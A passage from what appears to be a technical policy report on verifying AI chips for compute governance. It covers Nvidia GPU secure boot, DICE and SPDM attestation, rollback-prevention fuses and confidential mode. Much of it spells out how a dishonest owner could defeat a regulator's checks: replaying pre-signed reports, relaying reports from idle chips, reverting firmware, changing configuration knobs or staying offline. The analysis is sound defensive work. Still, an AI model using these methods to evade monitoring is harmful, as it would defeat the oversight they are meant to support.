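According to Wang, SEC2 has no part in the boot sequence on Hopper and Blackwell. The forum answer, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an Nvidia engineer, lists the boot order as external root, FSP, GSP, then SEC2. Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the handover from the GSP to SEC2 because it happens inside the GPU. They infer from Nvidia's driver code that on Blackwell the GSP can start through SEC2 as well as through the FSP.

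These accounts could all be correct. Wang's sequence ends once the resource manager is running, so SEC2 might start later, and Blackwell might have a second route that Nova doesn't use. A second route would matter to a regulator because premise 2 fails if any route to a working GPU has a weaker signature check.

The sources also disagree about which processor holds the identity key. Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2 can read it, yet they also write that the identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. According to the forum answer, the GSP signs the reports. In Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides, the H100 diagrams label the FSP, the GSP and the identity-key fuses but not SEC2, which appears in the A100 diagram. SEC2 may guard the identity key while the GSP signs with the attestation key derived from it, but no public source confirms this.

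Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security, since all of them are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a tenant who trusts the whole GPU, but a regulator has more reason to care which processor does the work. Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 accepts work from both user programs and the kernel driver, whereas the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver. If SEC2 holds the key, an owner has more ways to send it malformed input and look for a bug that exposes the key.

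### What a signature does and does not assert

A valid signature is evidence that Nvidia approved the code, but not that the code is correct or does what a regulator wants.

Suppose a regulator persuades Nvidia to add a counter to its firmware that records how many operations each GPU performs. Nvidia's programmers use a 32-bit counter that goes up by one for every trillion operations. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations per second would fill it in about 50 days, and the counter would then restart from zero. An auditor who read it every three months would get a total that was far too low. Secure boot would still correctly accept the firmware, because it would be genuine.

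Even if the counter worked, Nvidia would have signed many earlier releases without one. Secure boot guarantees that the running firmware is an image the GPU accepts, which is enough for the regulator only if every such image follows the regulator's rule. When Nvidia ships the first release with a counter, the GPU will still accept all the old ones unless it has some way to refuse them. The owner decides which release to run, because the first mutable code and the resource manager typically come with the driver, and the owner chooses the driver.

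Nvidia can also add to *S* at any time, for example by signing a special release without the counter for one customer or for the US government. An American regulator could forbid this by law and punish Nvidia for violations, but the other side in a treaty could not. Nor could the other side tell from a valid signature whether Nvidia had signed an exception.

### Settings that the signature does not cover

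The same signed firmware can behave differently depending on its settings. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP provides a protocol, Product Reconfiguration Control, that lets software read and change some settings without a firmware update. These settings, which Wang calls "knobs", include confidential mode, memory error correction, the configuration of NVLink (Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs) and whether several virtual machines can share the GPU.

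Each knob has an identifying number and two values. The active value applies until the next boot. The persistent value is stored in the InfoROM, a part of the GPU's permanent storage, and takes effect on later boots. Nova reads the virtual-machine knob before it loads any firmware, because the value affects how Nova sets up the GPU.

If Nvidia added a knob so that customers outside the scheme could turn off the operation counter, an owner inside the scheme could set the knob's persistent value to "off" and restart the GPU. The GPU would then stop counting operations, but the firmware's signature would still be valid because the image wouldn't have changed.

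Owners already control whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the host, or the separate controller that manages the server, writes the chosen mode to the GPU's memory and then resets the GPU. This is sensible in the cloud, where the owner needs to prepare GPUs for different customers, and a tenant can check the mode in the attestation report and go elsewhere if it is wrong. But an owner trying to avoid a rule would choose the wrong mode on purpose.

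A regulator would therefore want a rule that nobody can turn off, or that can be turned off only with a command the regulator has signed. Wang doesn't say which knobs an owner can change or whether the FSP requires permission to change any of them. The stored values also need protection, because an owner with the right equipment might rewrite the memory directly.

### Why a rule could go in firmware at all

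An owner could delete a rule from the driver and recompile it, because the driver runs on the owner's CPU and Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel part. If premise 2 holds, the owner can neither edit the firmware nor write a replacement. The owner also can't leave it out, because the resource manager initializes the GPU and allocates its resources, and the published boot sequence includes no way to skip it.

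Nvidia could put the offline licence check in either the FSP's firmware or the resource manager. The FSP could simply refuse to start the GSP without a valid licence, but if it checked only at startup, an owner could avoid renewing the licence by never turning the GPU off. The resource manager keeps running, so it could check the licence every hour and slow the GPU down when the licence expired. But it also handles many more commands from the driver than the FSP does, which gives an owner more chances to find a bug.

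In either place, the firmware could contain the regulator's public key and accept only licences that the regulator had signed. Nvidia then couldn't issue licences itself, but it could still sign new firmware that didn't require one. A treaty body could prevent this by requiring GPUs to accept only firmware that both it and Nvidia had signed. The check for the second signature would have to be in the boot ROM, because if it were in replaceable firmware, Nvidia could sign a version without it. Nvidia can't change the boot ROM of a GPU it has already made, so this would work only for new chips.

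## Measured boot and attestation with DICE and SPDM

Secure boot accepts any firmware release Nvidia has signed, so a regulator who needs a particular release has to find out which one a GPU started. Premise 3, that the chip truthfully reports which firmware it loaded, is supposed to make this possible, even though the report comes from a machine the owner controls.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is an industry standard that makes a chip's keys depend on its firmware, so altered firmware can't sign with the original firmware's key. Another industry standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), defines the messages that a computer uses to authenticate a device, read its firmware hashes and open an encrypted session with it.

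### How DICE derives keys from firmware

DICE starts with a unique device secret, *U*, which is different in every chip. At each reset, trusted code (usually the boot ROM) hashes the first mutable code, here called stage 1, and combines the hash with *U*:

*S*₁ = KDF(*U*, H(stage 1))

KDF is a one-way key derivation function, so someone who knows *S*₁ and the hash can't recover *U*. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two options for it. One is H(*U* || H(stage 1)), where || joins two values end to end. The other is HMAC(*U*, H(stage 1)), where HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a message using a hash function. The specification describes HMAC as stronger, because a plain hash gives only about half as many bits of security.

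The chip must then block all access to *U* until the next reset, and only after that may stage 1 start. In later steps, the latest secret takes the place of *U*, which Google's *Open Profile for DICE* reserves for the first step:

*S*₂ = KDF(*S*₁, H(stage 2))

*S*₃ = KDF(*S*₂, H(stage 3))

Each stage has to erase its own secret before it starts the next stage.

These secrets stay inside the chip, and the firmware uses them to generate key pairs. In the version that *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes, stage 1 generates two pairs. The first depends only on *S*₁ and serves as the device identity key. The second also depends on the hash of stage 2. Stage 1 uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the second key, then passes only the second key and its certificate to stage 2. The certificate can also contain the hash of stage 2, so a verifier can identify the firmware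 the key belongs to.

Suppose an owner changes one byte of stage 2 on a chip that doesn't block altered firmware. With made-up values shortened to four digits, the result might look like this:

| Value | Derived from | Original stage 2 | Altered stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*₁ | *U* and stage 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Identity key | *S*₁ | 90ab | 90ab |
| *S*₂ | *S*₁ and stage 2 | 3f52 | d806 |
| *S*₃ | *S*₂ and stage 3 | b417 | 61ce |

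The chip still has the same identity, but every later key is different. *S*₃ changes because it depends on *S*₂, even though nobody modified stage 3.

The altered stage 2 has a new key and a certificate containing its own hash. It could send a verifier the old certificate instead, but it couldn't sign the verifier's random number with the old key. Calculating that key requires *S*₁, which stage 1 has already erased.

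This protection fails if a secret leaks. If the genuine stage 2 has a bug that exposes its private key, an owner can copy the key and use it from any firmware or a laptop. Updating stage 2 gives the chip a new key, but the old key and certificate still match, so the verifier must also stop accepting certificates for the faulty release.

Changing stage 1 is more disruptive because it changes *S*₁ and therefore the device's identity, so even a legitimate update requires the maker to certify the chip again. Some makers avoid this by putting stage 1 in read-only memory, which is why the Trusted Computing Group now calls it "first measured code" instead of "first mutable code".

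No hash covers the code that performs the first measurement. On some chips the maker can update that code, and according to the specification, such an update doesn't change *S*₁. DICE therefore gives a verifier evidence about everything after the root of trust, but the verifier has to trust the root itself without evidence.

### The SPDM message sequence

DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, publishes SPDM. Version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) came out in May 2025, and the SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), the following February. An exchange between a computer and a device has five main steps:

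1. **Capabilities.** The two sides agree on a protocol version, features and cryptographic algorithms. An attacker on the cable could alter these messages to make both sides choose a weak algorithm. To prevent this, both sides keep a transcript, and the device's later signature covers it. If the two transcripts differ, the signature check fails.
2. **Certificates.** The device sends its certificate chain, and the computer checks that the chain leads to a maker it trusts. This prevents an impostor from using a key that no maker has certified. But certificates are public, so an impostor could still send a copy of a genuine one.
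3. **Challenge.** The computer sends a fresh random number and the device signs it. An impostor with a copied certificate fails here because it doesn't have the private key. A recording of an earlier reply fails too.
4. **Measurements.** The device sends its firmware hashes, signed together with another fresh random number. This prevents an attacker on the cable from changing the hashes or replaying ones from before the firmware changed.
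5. **Key exchange.** Each side sends a new temporary public key, and both sides calculate the same shared secret from them (a Diffie-Hellman exchange). The device signs its part. Otherwise an attacker could let the genuine device pass the first four steps, then take over the connection.

According to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), a computer can request a device's measurements before authenticating it, but the SPDM standard discourages this because the request clears the transcript that the challenge relies on. The device can also ask the computer for a certificate, but for a GPU in a cheating owner's server this would be useful only if the owner couldn't obtain an acceptable one.

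*Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) found that SPDM setup took tens of milliseconds in an implementation on a simulated device. At that speed, a regulator could ask for a report every hour without noticeably slowing a training run.

SPDM has had design flaws. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, built a mathematical model of all of SPDM 1.2, broke its authentication, and proved a repaired version secure. That proof doesn't automatically apply to every product that uses SPDM. For example, AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a joint project with Nvidia to implement part of an earlier version, 1.1.0, in firmware.

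### How an H100 produces a report

On an H100, the SPDM exchange takes place between the driver and the GPU. A remote tenant or regulator isn't a party to it and has to get the results from software on the owner's machine. Gu and colleagues and Nertney describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. At each full reset, the GPU derives its attestation key again from the fused secret and firmware measurements, and the identity key certifies it.
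2. The driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor before the resource manager starts. The two sides use the shared secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The verifier checks the five-certificate chain and its revocation status, as described earlier.
4. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report containing that number, 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key.
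5. The verifier uses those versions to download two lists of reference hashes from Nvidia. One covers the driver release and the other the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. Nvidia signs each list, and the verifier checks that signature and its certificates too.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference hashes. If any of them don't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

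If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, found that the GPU wouldn't run any work until it was in this state. It also found that the attestation report doesn't show whether the GPU is in this state.

Each of the 64 records contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. According to CENSUS, the measurements also cover the fuses. The report can therefore reveal some changes that a firmware signature can't, but a regulator who cared about a particular setting would need Nvidia to confirm that one of the records covers it.

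The verifier downloads the reference hashes for whichever release the GPU reports, so a match shows only that the GPU is running a release Nvidia has published. That release may be an old one without the regulator's operation counter, so the regulator has to add its own rule about which releases are acceptable.

### Is this DICE?

Nvidia doesn't seem to claim that the H100 uses DICE. Nertney never mentions it, and Nvidia's list of what establishes trust in an H100 includes only secure and measured boot, an SPDM session and a signed set of measurements.

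The H100's attestation key works much like a DICE key. It depends on both the firmware and a secret in the chip, and the identity key certifies it. But the H100's identity key is in fuses and stays the same after a firmware update, whereas DICE would derive that key from *U* and the first mutable code.

The list of 64 records follows the approach of the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers that stores boot measurements and signs them on request. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) contrasts this with DICE, where each stage folds its measurement into the secret it passes on. The H100 uses elements of both approaches.

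DICE requires the chip to block access to *U* before stage 1 runs, so a bug in any later firmware can't expose it. The most important open question is whether an H100 locks its fused secrets at that point, which Nertney doesn't say. If the H100 doesn't lock them, a bug in replaceable firmware could expose a GPU's permanent identity as well as its current attestation key.

Anyone who stole the attestation key could produce a valid signature over any 64 hashes they chose. Resetting the GPU wouldn't change the key, because the same firmware always derives the same one. So premise 3 holds only as long as the firmware that can use this key neither leaks it nor signs false measurements.

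### Nvidia's four roles

Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its keys, publishes the reference hashes and usually runs the service that checks the report. If Nvidia were dishonest, or if a government could give it secret orders, any one of these roles would be enough to deceive a verifier:

- As chip maker, it could build a GPU that reports the wrong hash.
- As certificate issuer, it could certify a key on a laptop, which could then sign any report.
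- As publisher of reference values, it could add the hash of a special firmware image to the list for an ordinary release.
- As operator of the checking service, it could approve a report that should have failed.

Some of these would be easier to catch than others. A list of reference hashes is a signed document, so regulators in different countries could save their copies and compare them. A false approval could also be detected if the regulator kept the original report and checked it again elsewhere. A chip that misreports its firmware would be much harder to detect.

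CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation key, so Intel could change a report and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. If Nvidia really does destroy its copies of each GPU's identity key, it can't forge reports this way for an existing GPU, but it could still certify a new key.

Even a genuine hash match only identifies the firmware image and does not show what the image does. CENSUS rebuilt one of Intel's attestation components from its public source code and got the same hash as Intel's official version, so anyone can read the code and know that it is what the hash refers to. Nobody outside Nvidia can do this with the H100's firmware because its source code is closed. The regulator therefore still depends on Nvidia to explain what that firmware does.

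In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, a new owner can have its own certificate authority endorse the chip's identity, according to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*. A treaty body could endorse AI chips in the same way, so that verifiers wouldn't have to rely on the maker's certificates alone, but the body would still have to trust whoever manufactured the silicon.

### Nvidia's checking service and the alternatives

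The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service performs the checks on its own servers. According to Nertney, software on the customer's side generates the random number, gets the signed report from the GPU and sends both to the service. The service checks the signature, certificates and hashes, then returns a signed token with the results. It can also apply a policy that accepts known mismatches, so a regulator should look at the detailed results as well as the overall verdict.

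Nvidia designed this process for tenants, and a regulator can't safely copy it unchanged. A tenant generates the random number within its own protected software. If a regulator let the owner generate it instead, the owner could create 52 random numbers before smuggling a GPU abroad and have the GPU sign a report for each. The owner could then send one report to Nvidia's service every week for a year. Each token would carry the date on which the service checked the report, which could be months after the GPU signed it.

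The service tries to detect replays by storing each random number, along with a hash of the device's public key, for 24 hours. But the record is local to one server, so another server might accept the same report again. The 52 saved reports would not look like replays anyway, because each contains a different number. The regulator can fix this by choosing the number itself and checking that it appears in the report.

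Alternatively, the verifier can run the checks on its own computer:

| Where the check runs | What still comes from Nvidia | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's service | Certificates, reference hashes, revocation data and the verdict | A false or mistaken verdict |
| Verifier's computer, online | Certificates, reference hashes and revocation data | Errors in the verifier's own software |
| Verifier's computer, offline | Saved copies of the same data | A certificate that Nvidia has since revoked |

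CENSUS compared the same two approaches for Intel's processors. Checking the evidence directly took more work but left the client with one fewer party to trust. A client that accepts the service's token without comparing it with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. This matters even if the vendor is honest, since CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests.

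A regulator that uses local verification should have the owner send it the raw report, then check the report on its own machines with its own software. If the checking program runs on the owner's machine, the owner can edit it to print "passed". A government that distrusted Nvidia's cloud service could check reports this way today, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference hashes.

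### Relaying a genuine report

A genuine, recent attestation report can still describe the wrong machine. Suppose a bank rents an H100 in confidential mode. The cloud company connects the bank to machine A, whose GPU is in ordinary mode so that the company can read its memory. When the bank sends a random number, the company forwards it to machine B, which has an H100 in confidential mode, and returns machine B's report. The signature, random number and hashes are all correct, so the bank uploads its data to machine A.

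A fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because machine B answers immediately. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) therefore lists freshness and a link to a particular device as separate requirements, and uses an automated tool to check that its protocol meets both.

The usual solution is to include a session key in what the device signs. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for small computers outside data centers, puts a temporary public key into the challenge and response, then uses it to set up an encrypted channel. If machine B's report contained a temporary key that B had just generated, the bank could encrypt its data with that key. The company could still pass the encrypted data to machine A, but A couldn't read it.

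With an H100 this takes two links, one from the bank to the protected virtual machine on the CPU and another from there to the GPU. CENSUS built a working example of the first on Google Cloud:

1. The client sends a random number to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine generates a key pair and a certificate. The Intel processor's attestation report includes the random number and a hash of the certificate.
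3. The client checks the report, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate.
4. Over that connection, the client asks the virtual machine to attest the GPU, and receives a token from Nvidia's service.
5. The client uploads its work over the same connection.

The client has now verified that it is talking to the virtual machine the processor measured. For the second link, it relies on software in that virtual machine to query the attached GPU over the SPDM session the driver opened. In this example, even the random number for the GPU came from the virtual machine.

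The driver is therefore critical, but the GPU's report doesn't cover it. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM setup while the GPU correctly reports that its own firmware is genuine. The processor's measurements have to cover the driver too, and the client has to check them. So anyone who wants to link an H100's report to a session must trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia.

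A tenant can usually arrange this because it chooses the software in its own virtual machine. A regulator doesn't choose the software in the owner's data center. It could require owners to run a virtual machine whose measurements it recognizes, but it would have to do so before the work began. According to Nertney, a GPU in confidential mode won't set up a new SPDM session until someone resets it, and the reset erases its memory. An inspector who arrived during a training run would have to go through the driver already running or destroy the work on the GPU.

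How much relaying matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. If it wants to know whether a particular GPU still exists and which firmware it has loaded, relaying does no harm, since only that GPU can sign with its key. But if it wants to know which GPUs carried out a certain training run, the owner could use unregistered chips for the run and have idle registered ones respond to the requests. Only a link between the report and the work itself would expose this. Even a properly linked session does not reveal the GPU's location, and the regulator would have to measure how long replies took to narrow it down.

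## Preventing a return to older firmware

Secure boot does not prevent an owner from going back to an old firmware release, because the maker's signature on that release never expires. Attestation can only show that this has happened. Nvidia acknowledges the problem in *Ratcheting*, its documentation of rollback prevention on its automotive chips.

An owner may want to return to an old release because it has an exploitable flaw or predates the operation counter. Nvidia can also sign software by mistake, as it did in 2021, when it published a developer driver that lifted a limit on cryptocurrency mining.

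### The security version number and the fused minimum

To prevent a return to older firmware, the maker usually puts a security version number, *v*, in each firmware image, and the chip keeps a minimum version, *m*, in its eFuses. The chip runs an image only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*.

The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. A maker might publish ten releases that all have security version 4, and move to 5 only when it wants to block all earlier releases. Owners can switch freely among those ten, which is useful when a new release causes problems.

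The signature has to cover the version number, or an owner could change a 4 to a 5. On its automotive chips, Nvidia stores this number in the signed part of a header at the start of the firmware image.

The minimum version can only go up, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. In ordinary binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean changing two 1s back to 0s, so chips usually blow one fuse per step instead, writing 3 as 0111 and 4 as 1111. This takes far more fuses, since 32 of them can count only to 32 this way but to more than four billion in binary.

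If a blown fuse later read as 0, it would lower the minimum firmware version the chip accepts. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, part of the documentation for the open-source Caliptra design, handles this by keeping several copies of each fuse and treating the fuse as blown if any copy reads 1. One copy is enough because fuses are much more likely to get stuck at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves.

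### From a new image to a blown fuse

Suppose a chip has a minimum of 4 and two storage slots, both holding a release with security version 4. The maker publishes a release with version 5. A careful update goes like this:

1. The owner writes the new image to the spare slot.
2. The boot code checks the image's signature.
3. It compares the image's 5 with the fused 4 and lets the image continue.
4. The new firmware starts. If it crashes, the chip restarts from the other slot, where the old release still passes because 4 ≥ 4.
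5. Once the new firmware is working, the chip copies it to the other slot.
6. The chip blows one fuse, which raises the minimum to 5. From now on it refuses the old release, despite its valid signature.

The chip blows the fuse last because that is the only step nobody can undo. If it blew the fuse at step 3 and the new firmware then crashed, the chip could not go back to the old firmware, and the owner might have to replace the board.

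The chip must check the firmware's signature before it blows any version fuses. Otherwise, an attacker who got it to accept an unsigned version number of 32 could make it blow them all. The chip would then reject all genuine firmware until the maker signed a release numbered 32. To prevent this, Nvidia's automotive chips can lock the fuses before the operating system starts.

On those chips, the boot software sets the minimum to the lower of the version numbers in the two slots, so a working backup always remains. It also checks the voltage and temperature before blowing a fuse. If they are unsuitable, it continues booting and tries again at the next boot.

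These precautions make sense for a car maker, but they would also help an owner who wanted to keep the old firmware available. The owner could run the new release from one slot and leave the old one in the other, and the minimum would never rise. Keeping the chip too hot or too cold whenever it started might have the same effect. The feature also stays off on these chips unless the customer blows a separate fuse. A governance scheme would need a version that gives the owner no control over any of these conditions.

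Where the chip compares version numbers also matters. An earlier boot stage can compare them before it starts an image, or the image can check its own number after it starts. Self-checking works only if the old release contains the check and has no flaw that lets an attacker skip it. For firmware on the chips' Falcon controllers, Nvidia describes only a self-check and lists the earlier-stage check as still to be determined.

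### Running out of fuses

A counter with 32 fuses allows 32 increases over the life of the chip. Two increases a year would use up the fuses in 16 years, which is longer than most data centers keep a GPU, but one a month would use them up in two years and eight months.

The chip keeps working after its counter is full. With the minimum stuck at 32, it will run a release with version 33, but it will also run every release with version 32. If a version 32 release has a flaw, the fuses can no longer block it.

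Manufacturers can make the counter last longer by raising the number only when necessary. The version list in Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers the company's own eight-GPU servers, suggests four firmware releases in 2025. Even if every release used a step, 32 fuses would last eight years at that rate. The quarterly updates in Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design would use fuses at the same rate. But a regulator would also need a step each time someone found a way around the licence check or the operation counter, and those discoveries might come quickly once owners had a reason to look.

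Counter sizes vary widely. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes one with 255 steps. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra has a 128-bit field for its firmware's security version number and a single fuse that turns off the version check. Anyone who could blow that fuse could go back to any signed release, so a regulator would need to know who has access to it.

A chip with many firmware components may not have enough fuses to give each its own counter. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson Orin computers, made for robots and other embedded uses, work within this limit. A signed table lists the minimum version for each later component, and one fused counter with 128 steps protects the table. An owner can't edit the table without breaking its signature, and can't restore an older table because the counter excludes it. However, raising the minimum for any component requires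 a new table and uses up a step of the shared counter.

Something similar could work on an H100. If the licence check were in the resource manager, the first mutable code could contain the minimum allowed version of the resource manager, and fuses could protect the first mutable code. Without such a link, an owner could combine new boot code with an old resource manager that had no licence check.

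### Revoked keys and counters outside the chip

A maker can also block old firmware by cancelling the key that signed it, instead of counting versions. It signs old releases with key A and new ones with key B, then has the chip blow a fuse that makes it reject key A. Intel's *AN 933* (2020) describes this for the Stratix 10, a chip whose circuits customers can configure. After a key is cancelled, the chip rejects everything the maker signed with it, including good releases, and the maker needs a new key for each cancellation. Chips tend to have room for only a few cancellations. For example, CHIPS Alliance allocates four bits to revoking elliptic-curve keys in Caliptra's fuse layout.

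A maker can also publish a list of revoked certificates, which uses no fuses and has no fixed limit. But the chip has to receive the current list. If the list comes through the owner's machine, the owner can substitute an older one that the maker also signed. A remote verifier can get its own copy, but it can only refuse to trust a GPU running outdated firmware.

Storing the minimum firmware version in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board would solve the exhaustion problem, since flash can be rewritten thousands of times. But the owner can rewrite it too. The owner could copy the flash contents while the minimum is 4, install an update that raises it to 5, and then write the old copy back. Signing the contents wouldn't prevent this because the old copy was genuine. The accelerator would need either internal memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state or a flash chip with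 a protected counter, though that chip would be another component the owner could attack.

### What Nvidia documents for its data-center GPUs

Nertney lists software rollback attacks among the threats that the H100's confidential mode is designed to handle, but doesn't explain how the GPU stops them. Most of the details above come from Nvidia's automotive and embedded chips, so they show that Nvidia can build a fused counter but not how an H100 uses one.

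Linux driver code gives more direct evidence for Ampere. The Linux kernel's *ga102.rs* refers to fused version registers for each controller and each piece of firmware. The driver reads the fused version to decide which signature to use with a heavy-secured program, according to a comment in the kernel's *hal.rs*. An owner could make the driver choose a different signature, so any protection must come from the GPU rejecting the wrong one.

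The clearest statement for Hopper is a note in Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* about the firmware for HGX boards, which carry eight GPUs and go into other companies' servers. For customers using Nvidia's confidential-computing features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported".

This could mean that a fuse makes the GPU reject the old firmware. It could also mean that only the update tool refuses it, in which case an owner might write to the flash memory directly, or merely that Nvidia won't help if something breaks. Nvidia's (2025) release notes for its confidential-computing software list 1.8.0 as the minimum version for using confidential mode on an H100 or H200, but don't mention rollback.

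Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same wording for a network card, where downgrading below version 40.45.1020 is "not supported". Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for the DGX B200, a Blackwell server, is more definite and states that rolling back the retimer firmware from bundle 26.07.1 will fail (a retimer is a small chip that cleans up signals between components). The *Known Issues* page for the DGX H100 and H200 describes the same restriction from bundle 26.07.2. But the retimer firmware has the same version in the old and new bundles, so a comparison of version numbers can't be what blocks the rollback, and a failed downgrade doesn't prove that a chip has a minimum version set in fuses.

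Other downgrades seem to be routine. Nvidia's update guide for the DGX H100 has a section on forcing a firmware downgrade, and Nvidia advises operators to retry if a downgrade fails with a certain error.

A regulator with a spare H100 could test this by installing version 1.8.0 and then trying to load 1.7.1, both with Nvidia's tools and by writing directly to the flash memory. If the old firmware ran, Nvidia's note would be no use for governance. If the GPU rejected it, the regulator would know that the protection covered those two releases, but not how many more times the counter could advance.

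Attestation could reduce the need for such tests. According to Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, the external root of trust on the switch trays that connect GB200 systems reports hashes of the anti-rollback fuses and the security version numbers of the firmware in both slots. A verifier can compare the fuse hashes with Nvidia's reference values. If a GPU reported the same information, a regulator could tell whether an owner running the new release could still return to the old one.

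### Owners who never update

Suppose Nvidia adds the operation counter in a release with security version 5, and three owners want to run version 4 instead. The first has installed the new release and wants to go back. The second has not installed it. The third keeps its GPUs on a network that no outside update or request can reach.

| Owner's strategy | Fused minimum | Result of starting version 4 |
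|---|---|---|
| Return to old firmware after updating | 5 | GPU refuses |
| Never install the new firmware | 4 | GPU runs normally |
| Keep the GPU offline | 4 | GPU runs normally |

A fused minimum prevents an owner from returning to older firmware only if they have already updated, because the chip raises the minimum only after running the new release. On a GPU that never runs that release, the rule *v* ≥ *m* will always permit version 4.

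Attestation does distinguish between the other two owners. If the owner that ignored the update answers a regulator's request, its attestation report will show the old firmware. The owner with the isolated GPUs can send nothing and blame a broken server.

The problem is much easier for chips that Nvidia hasn't yet sold. Nvidia's automotive chips have a separate set of fuses that Nvidia blows on the production line and that software can't program. The chip adds the value of these fuses to the value from later updates. If Nvidia did the same with new GPUs and set the minimum version to 5, they would never run version 4. For GPUs already in data centers, somebody has to persuade or compel the owner to install the update.

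### Ways to force an update

Updating an Nvidia server takes some effort even for a willing owner. Nvidia says that firmware for the DGX B200 doesn't download automatically and that operators must update the whole GPU tray rather than a single GPU. Some older versions also need an intermediate update before the latest one.

Offline licensing is the strongest way to compel updates, if the regulator renews licences only for GPUs that have installed the latest release. Because the licence expires on the chip, this works even if the owner keeps the GPU offline. The 2024 proposal for minimal firmware-based licensing relies on rollback prevention, since an owner could otherwise reinstall older firmware that doesn't require a licence.

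But the firmware already on the GPU has to contain the expiry check. An owner who has never installed a release with licensing has no licence that can expire, so this method can enforce every later update but not the one that introduces licensing.

The GPU also has to measure time in a way the owner can't manipulate. If it takes the date from the host computer, the owner can set the clock back. If it stores its remaining hours in flash, the owner can restore an old copy, just as with a version counter. The GPU can avoid both problems by generating a random number each time it starts and accepting only a licence that contains that number. It can then count down the hours in its internal memory, and a restart requires a new licence.

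Refusing service is gentler and doesn't need new firmware on the GPU. Tenants can decline to use an outdated GPU, and Nvidia can withhold support or make new software depend on new firmware. The 1.8.0 requirement for confidential mode already works this way, so a cloud company that wants to sell that feature on its H100s has to update. But an AI laboratory that trains its own models on its own GPUs may not need confidential mode, and a smuggler's customer doesn't expect support from Nvidia.

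### When the new firmware is worse

Forced, irreversible updates can hurt owners who are doing nothing wrong. According to Nvidia's release notes, HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 made a GPU or NVLink switch more likely to lose its internal connection to the server during a power cycle. Operators had to reboot the server to restore the connection, and Nvidia fixed the fault in 1.7.0.

If 1.6.0 had raised the fused minimum, owners who had installed it could not have gone back to the previous release and would have had to live with the fault until 1.7.0 was ready. If an expiring licence had also required 1.6.0 by a certain date, owners who knew about the fault and wanted to wait would have had to either install the faulty release or accept a slower cluster. With a worse fault, such as wrong results in long calculations, a laboratory could lose weeks of training.

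A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring owners to install a new release some time before the GPU blows the fuse that blocks older ones. Owners might have to install the release within 30 days, but the GPU would raise its minimum version only after 90 days, once thousands of machines had run the release without trouble. Until then, a dishonest owner can still go back to the old firmware. If the old firmware has a flaw that exposes the GPU's identity key, one day is enough to copy the key, and raising the minimum version later won't remove the copy.

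## When the chip's owner is the adversary

Premise 4 is that a chip's identity, secure boot and reports can withstand an owner who wants to break them. Nvidia doesn't promise this for any of its GPUs. The closest thing it sells is confidential mode, which protects a tenant from the GPU's host machine, and so from the company that runs it.

### What confidential mode does

A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so encryption alone can't protect a tenant's work while it runs. Confidential mode encrypts data outside the GPU and puts barriers around the GPU.

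The tenant's program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the server's processor encrypts that machine's memory. The GPU can't read this memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with a key that it shares with the GPU and puts the result in ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the encryption as 256-bit AES-GCM, which adds a tag to each message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if anyone has altered it. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so the same data looks different each time and a recorded message fails if someone resends it. Eight-GPU Hopper servers encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs, while Blackwell encrypts both.

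Inside the GPU, the decrypted data stays in a protected region of memory that the host can't read. According to Gu and colleagues, once one of the GPU's compute engines has used this region, the hardware blocks that engine from using memory outside it. Separate copy engines move data out of the region and encrypt it on the way.

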